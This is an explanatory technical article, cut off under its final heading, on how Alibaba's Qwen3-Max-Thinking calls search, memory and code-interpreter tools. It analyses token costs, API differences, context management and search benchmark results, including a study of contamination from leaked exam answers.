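# Adaptive tool calling in Qwen3-Max-Thinking: search, memory and code interpreter

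## What Alibaba released and what it disclosed

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Alibaba announced it on 26 January 2026, the date on the launch message that TestingCatalog reproduced, and presented it as its most capable reasoning model so far. Anyone can use it in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chat application. Developers can also access it through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's developer platform, as qwen3-max-2026-01-23.

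While answering in Qwen Chat, the model can search the web, consult what it has stored about the user, or write and run Python code, without the user having to switch these tools on first. Alibaba calls this adaptive tool use and has published one paragraph on how it built the feature.

### The model in plain terms

A language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often pieces of words. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, gradually adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well. They then train it further so that it responds to questions with useful answers.

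Alibaba Cloud said in a news article about the launch that Qwen3-Max-Thinking has over one trillion parameters. A launch report from the Chinese technology press, 量子位's *那个用半成品刷爆SOTA的Qwen3超大杯推理版,现在正式上线* (2026), adds that the training text totaled 36 trillion tokens. No more exact figures are available, and Alibaba Cloud says in a note in its developer documentation, *Model list*, that it does not disclose parameter counts for its commercial models.

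Alibaba has not released the model's weights (its trained parameters), so nobody outside the company can run the model on their own machines or inspect its internals. *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* had already described the underlying Qwen3-Max as a closed-weights model. Outsiders have only Alibaba's descriptions and the model's responses to their requests. The model handles only text. EmpirioLabs, a reseller, lists text as the sole input and output on its *Qwen3 Max* product page.

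Qwen3-Max-Thinking is Alibaba's name for the January version when it runs in a mode that reasons before answering. The same model can also answer straight away. In thinking mode, it first writes out its working in a reasoning trace, where it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Alibaba Cloud allows up to 81,920 tokens for this trace and up to 32,768 for the answer. The context window, the most text the model can process at once, is 262,144 tokens, or very roughly 200,000 English words. It has to hold the conversation so far, the reasoning and anything a tool returns.

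A language model can only produce text, so it cannot open a web page or run a program on its own. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, outside software carries it out, and the model reads the result as text before it continues writing. On launch day, 量子位 described a simple case. A reporter told the model that memory-chip prices were soaring and asked which stocks this had affected, with a chart of their prices. The request did not mention any tools. The sidebar that displays the reasoning showed the model first collecting material from the web, then calling the code interpreter to analyse the data and draw the charts. The finished report arrived in under a minute. This single run shows that the model can choose two tools and use them in a sensible order, but not how reliably the model does so.

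### Alibaba's paragraph, claim by claim

The Qwen team's launch post, *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits*, hosted on Alibaba Cloud's community site, is mostly about benchmark scores and a separate technique for using more computation on each question. Only five sentences cover tool use. The first four contain everything Alibaba has disclosed about how it developed the ability, and the last is advertising.

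The team's first claim is that users no longer have to choose tools before each task, as earlier approaches required, because the model "autonomously selects and leverages" search, memory and the code interpreter during a conversation. In the memory-chip example, a reporter selecting tools by hand would have had to work out beforehand that the question needed both fresh information and a plotting program. Many people would switch on search and forget the plotting program, or leave everything off and get an answer from the model's training data, which may be months out of date.

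Tool calling in Qwen3-Max predates the January version. Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates*, a log of changes to Model Studio, describes an upgrade aimed at programming agents and tool calling in the September 2025 version. The January version adds access to Alibaba's own hosted tools in thinking mode, so the model can use them while it reasons.

The claim also holds in full only for Qwen Chat. According to Alibaba Cloud's *Web search*, a documentation page from March 2026, developers who use the model through Model Studio still have to enable the search tool in their request, and Alibaba recommends that they also enable page reading and the code interpreter. Alibaba chooses which tools are available in Qwen Chat, while developers choose them in Model Studio, and the model then decides whether to use them. Alibaba kept this division for later models. QwenCloud's *Extend Token Plan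 with web search, code interpreter, and more* says that Qwen3.7-Max and two smaller models call the appropriate tool automatically, but only once someone has enabled the tools.

The sets of tools differ as well. Qwen Chat offers search, memory and the code interpreter. For the same model in Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud lists web search, a web extractor that pulls the content out of a page, and the code interpreter. Memory is missing from that list. A developer who tests qwen3-max-2026-01-23 through Model Studio is therefore testing something close to the system in the launch post, but not quite the same system, and for the claims about memory the difference is decisive. (All of these are built-in tools, which Alibaba hosts and runs. Alibaba Cloud distinguishes them from function calling, where developers define tools of their own and the model asks for those.)

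The team writes that the model gained this ability through "initial fine-tuning for tool use", followed by further training on diverse tasks "using both rule-based and model-based feedback". Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on narrower material, here presumably examples of tool use. Rule-based feedback is a score from a fixed check, such as whether the final answer matches a known solution. Model-based feedback is a score from another model that judges the response, which is useful where no fixed check exists.

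The tool-use paragraph doesn't mention reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, but the natural reading is that the team used it. Reinforcement learning normally uses these two kinds of feedback, and at the top of the same post the team credits "substantial computational resources for reinforcement learning" for the model's general gains.

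The most consequential claim is about hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false or unsupported statements as fact. The team reports "empirically" observing that search and memory "effectively mitigate hallucinations", give access to current information and make responses more personal. The word "empirically" implies that somebody at Alibaba looked at results, but the post doesn't include them. In the news article, Alibaba Cloud drops the reference to observation and writes that the two tools "effectively reduce hallucinations", with no additional evidence. Readers of press coverage are likely to see this firmer version.

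The remaining sentence describes the purpose of the code interpreter, which lets users execute snippets of code and helps with complex problems that need computation. There is little to dispute in this description.

### What is missing

Someone who wanted to check or repeat this work would get stuck almost immediately.

Alibaba has not described the training data. "Diverse tasks" could mean anything from mathematics problems to simulated conversations, and the post does not include the number of tasks or identify who or what wrote the fine-tuning examples. Alibaba has also not published the reward formulas, which largely determine how "adaptive" the tool use is. If the reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct, training would not discourage pointless searches. A small penalty for each call would teach the model to hold back, perhaps too much.

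The post also doesn't include the share of conversations in which the model searches, runs code or consults memory, or the share in which it should have done so but didn't. It contains no measurements of hallucination, no test set for it, and no comparison of the model with and without tools.

Alibaba Cloud's benchmark table comes closest to such a comparison. It gives scores with and without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions across many expert fields. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores 30.2 without tools and 49.8 with them, a gain of 19.6 points. The four rival models gain between 8.3 points (Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and 15.7 points (DeepSeek V3.2). Qwen3-Max-Thinking ranks fourth of the five models without tools and first with them.

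That is decent evidence that tools help this model answer difficult questions correctly, and that they help it more than they helped its rivals. It is weak evidence about hallucination, because a score that counts correct answers marks both a confident falsehood and an honest "I don't know" as misses. It provides no evidence about memory, because an exam question has no user whose preferences the model could look up.

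The model's results are weaker on the four benchmarks that Alibaba lists under "tool use". It ranks third of five models on three of them and fourth on the other.

On the exam with tools, 量子位's launch report compared a score of 58.3 for Qwen3-Max-Thinking with 45.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking and 45.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. The 58.3 comes from a "heavy mode", in which the model works through a question over several rounds and carries lessons from each round to the next. The rivals' scores come from the main table, where Qwen3-Max-Thinking has 49.8, so its lead over Gemini 3 Pro there is 4.0 points rather than the 12.5 that the launch report implies.

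### Before and after January 2026

Alibaba released the parts of the system one at a time. The September 2025 snapshot of Qwen3-Max, a fixed version of the model, had tool calling but no thinking mode. Qwen Chat gained its memory feature in October 2025. On 3 November, Alibaba Cloud listed a thinking mode for a preview version of the model, and 量子位 reports that the early preview achieved perfect scores on problems from two mathematics competitions, AIME 25 and HMMT 25. The January release combined reasoning and tools in one model and, in Qwen Chat, let the model choose which tool to use.

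Automatic tool use set Qwen3-Max-Thinking apart for only about three weeks, until Alibaba released Qwen3.5-Plus, a cheaper model that also accepts images and video. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, quotes the Qwen researcher Junyang Lin as saying that the new model supports search and the code interpreter, and that people can use both in Qwen Chat "with Auto mode". The 16 February edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Model list* rates Qwen3.5-Plus as equal to Qwen3-Max on plain text. Qwen3.5-Plus has a context window of one million tokens, about four times as large as Qwen3-Max's, and its lowest input price is $0.40 per million tokens, against $1.20 for Qwen3-Max. The list still names Qwen3-Max as the most powerful model.

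Alibaba's current flagship is Qwen4-Max, which became generally available on 16 November 2026 after a limited preview that began on 11 November, according to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026). Alibaba released two other flagships between the January model and Qwen4-Max. The first was Qwen3.7-Max, for which QwenCloud's *qwen3.7 max* lists the same three built-in tools that the January model had in Model Studio: web search, web extractor and code interpreter. Qwen3.8-Max followed on 3 August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alibaba debuts Qwen3.8-Max model with 2.4T parameters* (2026), and Alibaba Cloud's documentation index lists built-in search, page fetching and code execution for it too. Judging from these predecessors, Qwen4-Max probably has these tools as well.

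It is unclear whether Alibaba still serves the January snapshot. Alibaba Cloud said in April 2026 that it generally maintains a snapshot until about one month after the next one appears, which suggests that the January snapshot has been retired or soon will be. However, the documentation index, which already covers Qwen3.8-Max, still includes qwen3-max among the models that can use the web extractor. Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* schedules one batch of models for retirement on 10 October 2026 and another on 19 January 2027, and separate notices list the models in each batch. The reseller EmpirioLabs announced that qwen3-max would stop working on its service on 8 September 2026. That date matches none of Alibaba's batches, so it may reflect the reseller's plans more than Alibaba's.

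Where the model is still offered, the date in its name shows which version it is. In April 2026, plain "qwen3-max" referred to the January snapshot in most of Alibaba's deployment regions, but in the region Alibaba Cloud calls Global it still referred to the September 2025 version, which has no thinking mode.

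## How a tool call happens in the middle of reasoning

In thinking mode, Qwen3-Max-Thinking can call a tool partway through its reasoning and continue reasoning with the result, several times if necessary. TestingCatalog's *Qwen3 Max Thinking debuts with focus on hard math code* (2026) describes this as interleaving tool calls with the reasoning process. A simpler way to give a language model web access is to run one search before it writes anything and paste the results in front of the question.

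### The loop

Suppose a user asks for 123 to the power of 21 and the code interpreter is available. Software on Alibaba's servers assembles a text for the model, containing the question, any earlier conversation and a description of each available tool. The model continues this text with its reasoning. If it uses the interpreter, it then writes a tool call containing a line of Python and stops. The server runs the Python, adds the result to the end of the text and starts the model again. The model processes the whole text from the beginning and either writes another call or answers the user.

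In pseudocode:

```
text = tool descriptions + conversation + question

repeat:
    output = model continues text    # reasoning, then a call or an answer
    add output to text
    if output ends with a tool call:
        result = server runs the tool
        add result to text
    else:
        send the answer to the user and stop
```

Alibaba has not published its server software, so this account is a reconstruction. Function calling is closely related, but developers run the tools themselves and so have to write the loop that handles the calls. Alibaba Cloud's *Create a response*, a documentation page for its current models, includes a working example. The developer's program runs the requested function, adds the call and its result to the conversation as a pair, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. It repeats this until the model responds without a call. With built-in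 tools, the developer sends one request, and Alibaba presumably runs much the same loop where the developer can't see it.

The tool descriptions and results are ordinary text to the model. Qwen's *Function Calling*, a guide to the team's open models, explains that function calling is "essentially implemented using prompt engineering", with a fixed template for the tools and calls. Qwen3-Max is closed, but it probably works similarly. In one of Alibaba's published examples, the model writes in its reasoning that it needs to call "the code_interpreter function" and pass in some Python, as it would with a function defined by a developer.

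Alibaba Cloud's *Code interpreter* (2026) divides the process into four stages:

1. Thinking: the model analyses the request and settles on an approach.
2. Code execution: the model writes Python code, which runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Alibaba's side.
3. Result integration: the model processes the result and works out what to do next.
4. Response: the model writes the answer.

The second and third stages can repeat. In the pseudocode, the model thinks and writes the code in its first pass (one run from reading the text to stopping). The server then runs the code, and the model begins its next pass by integrating the result. That pass ends in either another call or the response.

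In another Alibaba Cloud example, the user asks the model to compute 123 to the power of 23 and then divide the result by 5, using the interpreter separately for each step. The first program is `123**23`. The second is the 49-digit result, written out in full, followed by `/ 5`. The model therefore had to copy all 49 digits correctly from the first result into the second program. It could have put both steps in one program, but the user had asked for two runs.

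### What one call costs in tokens

Alibaba Cloud publishes the response to the request for 123 to the power of 21, in the pieces its servers streamed. Each piece includes a running token count that readers can use to check the loop.

This record is older than the model it is supposed to illustrate. The 7 November edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Code interpreter* (2025) contains the same stream, with the same request number and counts, but names the model as the preview version of Qwen3-Max. Alibaba later changed the model name to the January version and, in the most recent edition of Alibaba Cloud's *Code Interpreter*, to Qwen3.7-Plus. The record is therefore good evidence of how Alibaba's service handles a call, but it can't show how the January model behaves.

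The input is 287 tokens long when the model starts writing, and the question accounts for only a dozen or so. A similarly short request to the January model with no tools, shown in Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI Responses API reference* (2026), used 39 input tokens, so most of the 287 are presumably the description of the code interpreter and instructions for calling it.

The model writes 101 tokens before the interpreter runs, and the service counts 68 of them as reasoning. The other 33 are probably the call itself, including its formatting.

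After the interpreter has run, the input token count rises from 287 to 734. Alibaba Cloud adds up the tokens from every pass within a request, so the second pass read 734 − 287 = 447 tokens. If it reread the original 287 and the 101 that the model had already written, the other 59 were new. Alibaba doesn't label them, but they are probably the tool's result and its formatting.

The answer's length supports this. The output count rises by 50 while the model writes the result's 44 digits and a few other characters, so each digit takes about one token. The result would then account for about 44 of the 59 new tokens, leaving a plausible 15 for formatting. If the server had instead deleted the 68 tokens of reasoning before the second pass, there would be 127 new tokens, and 83 of them would be hard to explain.

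The whole request breaks down as follows. The figures for the second pass are differences between the running counts.

| Tokens | First pass | Second pass | Whole request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read by the model | 287 | 447 | 734 |
| Written as reasoning | 68 | 103 | 171 |
| Written as a call, answer or formatting | 33 | 59 | 92 |
| Total | 388 | 609 | 997 |

(It is a coincidence that 59 appears here as well. These are tokens that the model wrote in the second pass, mostly the final answer, and not the 59 new ones that it read.)

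The total of 997 tokens is larger than the most the model had in its context at once, which was 609 tokens at the end of the second pass. The difference of 388 is all the tokens from the first pass, which the service counted again when the model reread them.

Rereading matters much more when there are many calls. Let P be the starting text and s the number of tokens that each round adds, counting both what the model writes and what the tool returns. A request with n calls has n + 1 passes, and if every round is the same size, the total input is

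(n + 1) × P + s × n(n + 1)/2.

In the documented request, P is 287, s is 101 + 59 = 160 and n is 1, which gives 734. Ten such calls would take 11,957 input tokens in total, although the last pass would read only 1,887. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, and a web page can add far more than 160 tokens. Alibaba Cloud reports 2,004 input tokens for an example in which the model, with thinking mode off, answers a one-line question about Alibaba's share price after a single search.

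Making more tools available also seems to lengthen the starting text. In another example, Alibaba Cloud enables all three built-in tools and asks for 12 to the power of 3. The model calls the interpreter once, and the request uses 1,160 input tokens. Assuming two passes, the starting text was around 500 tokens, compared with 287 with the interpreter alone. The descriptions of the two web tools probably account for the difference, though this example uses a different interface and might differ in other ways.

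All of this has to fit in the context window. For its current models, Alibaba Cloud limits the input on one interface to about 80% of the window to leave room for tool calls and reasoning. It cuts off any input beyond that limit without an error message, so a developer who sends a very long document may not notice that the model read only part of it.

### Two levels of choice

On Model Studio, the model can call only the tools that the developer lists in the request. The `tool_choice` setting controls whether it calls them, and has three basic values. With "auto", the default, the model decides whether to call a tool. With "none", it can't call any. With "required", it must call a tool, but developers can use this value only if the list contains exactly one. A developer can therefore force a search by listing only the search tool, but can't use this setting to force the use of any particular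 tool when the list includes search, page reading and the code interpreter, the combination Alibaba recommends.

Thinking mode is a separate setting, and it is off by default in the January version of this interface. The code interpreter and the web extractor both need it. A developer has to turn on thinking, as well as list all three tools, to get the system that Alibaba advertised.

Alibaba also influences the model's decision through the tool descriptions. With function calling, developers write a description of each tool, which Alibaba Cloud says helps the model decide when and how to call it. Alibaba presumably writes the descriptions for the built-in tools, but it doesn't publish them. If it changed one from "use this for calculations" to "use this for difficult calculations" (invented examples), the model might call the interpreter less often, with no change to its training. Two tests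 of the same snapshot on different dates could therefore give different results.

### Qwen Chat and Model Studio

Qwen Chat and Model Studio compare as follows.

| | Qwen Chat | Model Studio |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tools | Search, memory, code interpreter | Web search, web extractor, code interpreter |
| Who makes them available | Alibaba | The developer, in each request |
| Who decides whether to call one | The model | The model, unless the developer restricts it |
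| Information about the user from past conversations | Memory | Nothing built in |

Page reading might not be a real difference, because Alibaba Cloud did not say whether the "Search" tool it announced for Qwen Chat opens pages or only reads search results.

Alibaba Cloud still lists no memory tool in Model Studio, although Alibaba has since added other tools there, including image search, searches of a developer's own documents and connections to outside services.

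One of the January examples shows how to continue a conversation, though it can look as if the model is choosing to retrieve a memory. A user tells the model "My name is John, please remember it" and then asks in a second request whether it remembers. The developer's program attaches the identifier of the first response to the second request, and the server puts the earlier exchange back in front of the model, so the model doesn't decide to look anything up. Alibaba Cloud keeps these identifiers valid for seven days. Nothing about John is available in a conversation that starts without the identifier. A developer who wants lasting memory has to store the facts and supply them, for instance through function calling.

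### Limits of the interfaces

Alibaba documents three request formats for using the built-in tools on Model Studio. Two of them, the Responses API and the Chat Completions API, are modeled on OpenAI's formats so that existing programs need few changes. The third, DashScope, is Alibaba's own. The tools work slightly differently in each.

The most awkward restriction is that the code interpreter and function calling can't be used in the same request. According to Alibaba Cloud, enabling both causes an error. A company that wants the model to fetch sales figures from an internal database through function calling and then analyse them in Python would have to split the job into two requests or provide its own Python tool.

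Alibaba's documentation is inconsistent about this, even in the current editions of the two pages. Alibaba Cloud says in its Responses API reference that the list of tools can mix built-in tools with a developer's own functions, and it makes no exception for the code interpreter. The ban may apply only to the other two formats, or the mixing may be meant for web search. A developer who depends on the combination would need to test it.

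Alibaba Cloud's *Web extractor* (2026) states that developers must enable both thinking mode and web search to use the extractor. Chat Completions and DashScope have no separate entry for the extractor, and developers get it by selecting a particular search strategy.

Those two formats also require streaming, in which the server sends the response in pieces as the model writes it. Qwen's *Code interpreter* states that code interpreter requests without streaming return an error in these formats, while the Responses API accepts them.

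### What an outside observer can see

The Responses API gives the fullest view of the loop. It returns a list of items in the order they occurred, with separate types for reasoning, the final message and each built-in tool.

Alibaba Cloud publishes a sample stream for a request to find the Alibaba Cloud website and extract key information from it. This stream probably comes from the January model, unlike the record for 123 to the power of 21. Its timestamp corresponds to 26 January 2026, the day of the launch, when the interface supported no other model.

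The first item is reasoning, in which the model plans to search for the address and then open the site with the extractor. A search call follows, with two web addresses as its sources. The next item is an extractor call that contains one of these addresses, a description of what to look for, and a summary of what the tool found there. The last item is the answer. The numbering skips one place after the search and another after the extraction. Alibaba has evidently shortened the sample, and the missing items are most likely further reasoning, which the loop would produce at those points.

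Two oddities in the sample make such records harder to rely on. The search item's query field contains only the words "Web search", which is unlikely to be what the model searched for. The token count at the end is also implausibly low. It shows 45 input tokens for the whole request, barely more than the 39 for a request with no tools, although Alibaba bills search results and extracted pages as input. Either the numbers are placeholders or this interface was not adding up all the passes when Alibaba recorded the sample.

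A code interpreter item contains the Python code, its output and an identifier that links runs in the same session. An auditor can therefore run the code elsewhere and compare the results. Searches are harder to check because the search item includes the addresses of the sources but not the text the model received from them, and the pages may have changed since.

The other two formats show less:

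| | Responses API | DashScope | Chat Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Separate items | One field | One field |
| Python code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Output of the code | Yes | Not in a field of its own | No |
| Search sources | Yes | On request | No |
| Number of interpreter calls | Yes | Yes | Not in Alibaba's examples |

DashScope's documented entry for an interpreter call contains the code but not its output. Readers see the output only if the model repeats it in its reasoning or answer, so a copying mistake would be hard to spot without rerunning the code.

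Chat Completions does not show the tool calls. Nothing arrives while the code is running, and the reasoning from before and after the call comes back in the same field. In one of Alibaba Cloud's examples, the only sign of where the two parts join is a missing space between a sentence that ends with the plan to compute `123**21` and one that begins by reporting that the calculation is complete. The model does write that it used Python, but this is generated text, and the response contains no code or call count to confirm it, so Chat Completions is the wrong interface for an audit.

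Even the Responses API doesn't show the descriptions of the built-in tools, which the model reads and which may affect whether it calls them. It is also unclear whether the API returns the full reasoning. In the January edition, the reasoning field is called a summary, but the text in the sample reads like the model's actual working. For Qwen4-Max, Alibaba Cloud returns the full reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary, in which case the full version arrives only in encrypted form.

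## Web search and page reading

In Model Studio, Qwen3-Max-Thinking can alternate between web search, which finds pages, and the web extractor, which opens them. It can use the content of one page to choose what to look for next.

### From a query to a page

The model first writes a query, and the search tool returns a ranked list of results. Alibaba Cloud publishes the list that qwen3-max received for the question "What is Alibaba's stock price?" Each of the nine entries has a number, a title and a web address, and the top three come from East Money, Sina Finance and Investing.com. The model must also have received some text from these pages, because its answer includes US and Hong Kong prices that appear in none of the titles.

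The search results can't have contained much text, because the whole request used 2,004 input tokens. That leaves fewer than 223 tokens per result, about a long paragraph, which is enough for a snippet, the short extract that search engines show under a title. *RE-TRAC* (2026), a paper on search agents (language models that search the web in a loop), describes a similar tool that returns five results per query, each with a title, an address and a snippet.

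A search snippet may be enough to answer a question about a share price. On Qwen Cloud, one of its documentation sites, Alibaba recommends using search alone for quick factual lookups and adding the extractor for questions about a particular page or research across many pages.

When the model opens a page, it also gives the extractor a goal that specifies what to look for. In the launch-day sample, the goal covered the company's profile, main products, latest news, free trials and menu structure. The result that Alibaba Cloud shows consists of "Evidence in page", which contains passages copied from the page, and "Summary", which paraphrases the content.

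*RE-TRAC* gives the same two headings for the page reader used with models from Tongyi, the Alibaba lab that develops Qwen. That tool fetches the page, extracts its main text and summarises whatever is relevant to the goal. Alibaba's extractor probably works the same way, with a second language model writing the summary. If so, Qwen3-Max-Thinking doesn't read the page itself, and it could notice a mistake in the summary only if the copied passages contradicted it. If the goal were badly worded, the extractor could also leave out the one sentence that mattered.

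The extractor also gives no error when it fails to read all or part of a page. According to Qwen Cloud, it returns nothing for pages behind a login or paywall, may cut off very long pages, and may miss PDFs and content that a page loads with JavaScript. The model then answers from whatever else it has, including its general knowledge. A user who asks for a summary of a paywalled article could get a plausible one that the model pieced together from the headline and a few snippets. Developers can check for this by looking at the extractor's output, which the Responses API includes.

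### The "agent" and "agent_max" strategies

In the Chat Completions and DashScope formats, developers choose between two search strategies for this model. With "agent", the model can read the results of each search and decide whether to search again. "Agent_max" adds the web extractor, which lets the model open pages. Qwen3-Max supports "agent" with or without thinking mode, but "agent_max" requires thinking mode. The Responses API has no such setting, but developers get much the same choice by listing web search alone or with the extractor.

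The "agent" and "agent_max" strategies can both search more than once, and the difference between them is page reading. In a later edition of its documentation, Alibaba Cloud defines "agent" as combining information over several rounds of calls to the search tool and the model. On its own, the earlier description of "agent_max" as the strategy in which the model "may search multiple times" could suggest that "agent" searches only once.

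Alibaba's search service normally lets developers force a search, restrict results to chosen sites or limit them to recent pages, but none of these options works with the "agent" and "agent_max" strategies. A developer can't, for example, use either strategy to have the model read full pages only from government websites.

Developers can get a list of the pages that a search returned in every format except Chat Completions. One table in the later documentation marks source citation as exclusive to DashScope, but this contradicts Alibaba's reference for the Responses API. The lists do not show which pages the model relied on. In the share-price example, the answer does not connect any price to any of the nine pages.

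### Fitting a long search into the context window

One search takes up little of a 262,144-token context window, but a hard question can require hundreds. In *Traverse*, Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) built a search agent on a small Qwen3.5 model and tested it on 185 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. In one set-up, software summarised the agent's history once it filled 90% of a context window of about that size. In the runs that reached this threshold, the agent took a median of 217 turns to get there, or a little over 1,000 tokens per turn.

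Qwen's February 2026 model card for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, the downloadable counterpart of Qwen3.5-Plus, describes a method called context folding. Once the tool results in the conversation reach a set total length, software deletes the earlier ones. A record of each search presumably remains in the conversation, but the deleted results are no longer available to the model, except for any parts it wrote down in its reasoning.

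Qwen also tested a "discard-all" strategy, which it attributes to DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The card doesn't explain the method, but Ma and colleagues use the same name for clearing the whole context when it is full and having the agent start again. On BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 with folding and 78.6 with discard-all. The model and the questions were the same, so the 9.6-point difference came from how the surrounding software handled old results.

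Ma and colleagues argue that long searches fill the context with irrelevant and misleading material, so an early mistake continues to influence later decisions. They let their agent decide when to summarise its findings and clear the rest, which it typically did at around 67,500 tokens, long before the context was full. Its average score was 65.23, against 54.95 with automatic summaries at 90% of the context limit.

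However, the agent took 218 turns on average when it managed its own context, instead of 112, so some of its gain may have come from searching for longer. The same problem affects the evidence for discard-all, because every reset gives the model a fresh window and more chances to find the answer.

The folding and discard-all scores are for Qwen3.5. The card lists a single BrowseComp score for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, without the strategy used to produce it. It is also unclear whether Alibaba uses folding in Qwen Chat or Model Studio.

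### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions, some with images, from dozens of academic subjects. Qwen3-Max-Thinking scored 30.2% without tools and 49.8% with them, the highest in the table. In heavy mode it scored 58.3, compared with 55.8 for ordinary parallel attempts that used about as many tokens, according to Alibaba Cloud. VentureBeat based its headline about the release on this exam.

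*Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives an independent score of 26% on this exam. It doesn't mention tools, but the model almost certainly had none, because the score is much closer to Alibaba's 30.2 without tools than to its 49.8 with them. Artificial Analysis also puts DeepSeek V3.2 about three points below the score in Alibaba's table (22% against 25.1), so its test is probably just a little stricter, and the gap of about four points for Qwen doesn't necessarily mean that Alibaba inflated its own model's score. Artificial Analysis offers no comparable check on the 49.8.

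The 19.6-point gain measures the effect of tools in general, so it is unclear how much came from search. Alibaba Cloud's news article mentions "search tools" in connection with expert-level questions, so the model could presumably search during the test. The code interpreter may also have contributed, since Alibaba recommends using it alongside search and it would help with questions that need calculation. To isolate the effect of search, Alibaba would have to publish a score with search on and all other tools off.

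The size of the gain also depends heavily on the test setup. In Qwen's February card, Qwen3.5 gains the same 19.6 points from tools, and Kimi K2.5 gains 20.1. But *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports gains of only 9.0 points for Kimi K2.6 (the next version), 8.0 for Seed 2.0 and 5.8 for MiniMax M2.5. It gave every model the same search software and counted a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeded. Allowing four attempts raises the no-tools score, which leaves less for search to add.

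Another possibility is that the model found the exam answers online. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam. It also warns against comparing full-exam scores with text-only scores, which tend to be higher. Qwen3-Max-Thinking can't process images, so comparing it with its rivals is fair only if they also answered the text-only version.

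*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such leaks occur. The team, which includes researchers from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, gave 149 biomedical questions from the exam to Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba search agent. The agent answered 15.4% correctly without web search and 24.8% with it. Because the team changed only web search, this 9.4-point gain isolates the effect of search better than Alibaba's 19.6-point gain, although the agent and the selection of questions are different.

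The agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer in three of the 149 cases, so copied answers could account for at most two percentage points of its accuracy. For 72 questions, including those three, its search results contained addresses of sites that suggested a copy of a test, such as dataset-hosting and exam-preparation sites. It answered 29.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 20.8% of the other 77.

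Wang and colleagues put the inflation on this exam at up to 4%, which matches the difference between the overall 24.8% and the 20.8%. The estimate depends on the two groups of questions being equally hard. The groups also contain only 21 and 16 correct answers, so the difference could easily be chance. The three confirmed leaks are better evidence, and suggest that leaked answers were a small part of this agent's gain. If Qwen3-Max-Thinking encountered leaks at a similar rate, most of its 19.6-point gain would remain.

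Online answers are a much bigger problem for older tests. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent found the answer online for nearly a quarter of the questions. In the main group of these questions, it answered 97.5% correctly. The same may happen with Humanity's Last Exam as more copies appear.

Some of the exam's questions are faulty. Without tools, Qwen3-Max-Thinking scores 37.6 on HLE-Verified, a checked and revised version of the exam. That is 7.4 points higher than its score on the original. On the original exam, a model gets credit for a faulty question if it finds the official answer online, but not if it works out the right answer.

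### The wider set of search tests

Alibaba's January release table contained one result under "agentic search", Humanity's Last Exam with tools. The February card for Qwen3.5 includes the same result and adds four others, with Qwen3-Max-Thinking included as an older model for comparison.

BrowseComp asks the model to identify something obscure from a set of clues, which usually takes a long chain of searches. The questions are hard for people too. To qualify as question writers for *LiveBrowseComp*, people had to solve two of ten BrowseComp questions, spending at least two hours before giving up. BrowseComp-zh is the Chinese-language counterpart. WideSearch requires the model to collect many pieces of information rather than find one hidden fact. Seal-0 consists of factual questions for which web searches tend to return conflicting or unhelpful results.

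| | Qwen3-Max-Thinking | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 49.8 | 45.5 | 43.4 | 45.8 | 50.2 | 48.3 |
| BrowseComp | 53.9 | 65.8 | 67.8 | 59.2 | 74.9 (discard-all) | 69.0 (folding), 78.6 (discard-all) |
| BrowseComp-zh | 60.9 | 76.1 | 62.4 | 66.8 | not given | 70.3 |
| WideSearch | 57.9 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 68.0 | 72.7 | 74.0 |
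| Seal-0 | 46.9 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 45.5 | 57.4 | 46.9 |

Qwen3-Max-Thinking comes last on BrowseComp, BrowseComp-zh and WideSearch. It shares third place on Seal-0, where every model except Kimi K2.5 is within three points of it. On Humanity's Last Exam it drops to second, because this table includes Kimi K2.5 and the January table didn't.

The contrast with the January announcement is partly due to selection, because the announcement included only the one search result on which the model beat its rivals. The weaker results came out about three weeks later. The tests also measure different abilities. Humanity's Last Exam mainly tests expert knowledge and reasoning, and a model that understands a question may need to look up only a formula or a definition. BrowseComp questions require less expertise and much more persistence. Qwen3-Max-Thinking seems good at using a few lookups to support difficult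 reasoning, but fairly poor at long searches.

Qwen's own experiment shows that the handling of old tool results can change a BrowseComp score by almost ten points, so we can conclude little about the models from comparing Qwen3-Max-Thinking's 53.9 with Kimi K2.5's 74.9. Context management is a less likely explanation for the gap on WideSearch, where Qwen used none, at least for Qwen3.5. Qwen3-Max-Thinking still scored 16.1 points below Qwen3.5 and 10.1 below the next-lowest model.

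Size did not hold Qwen3-Max-Thinking back on BrowseComp. It has over a trillion parameters, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which Ma and colleagues list with a score of 61.0, has about 35 billion. The agent they trained from that smaller model for long searches scores 72.8. The best models in their September 2026 comparison, Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, score 91.2 and 90.8.

### Where search goes wrong

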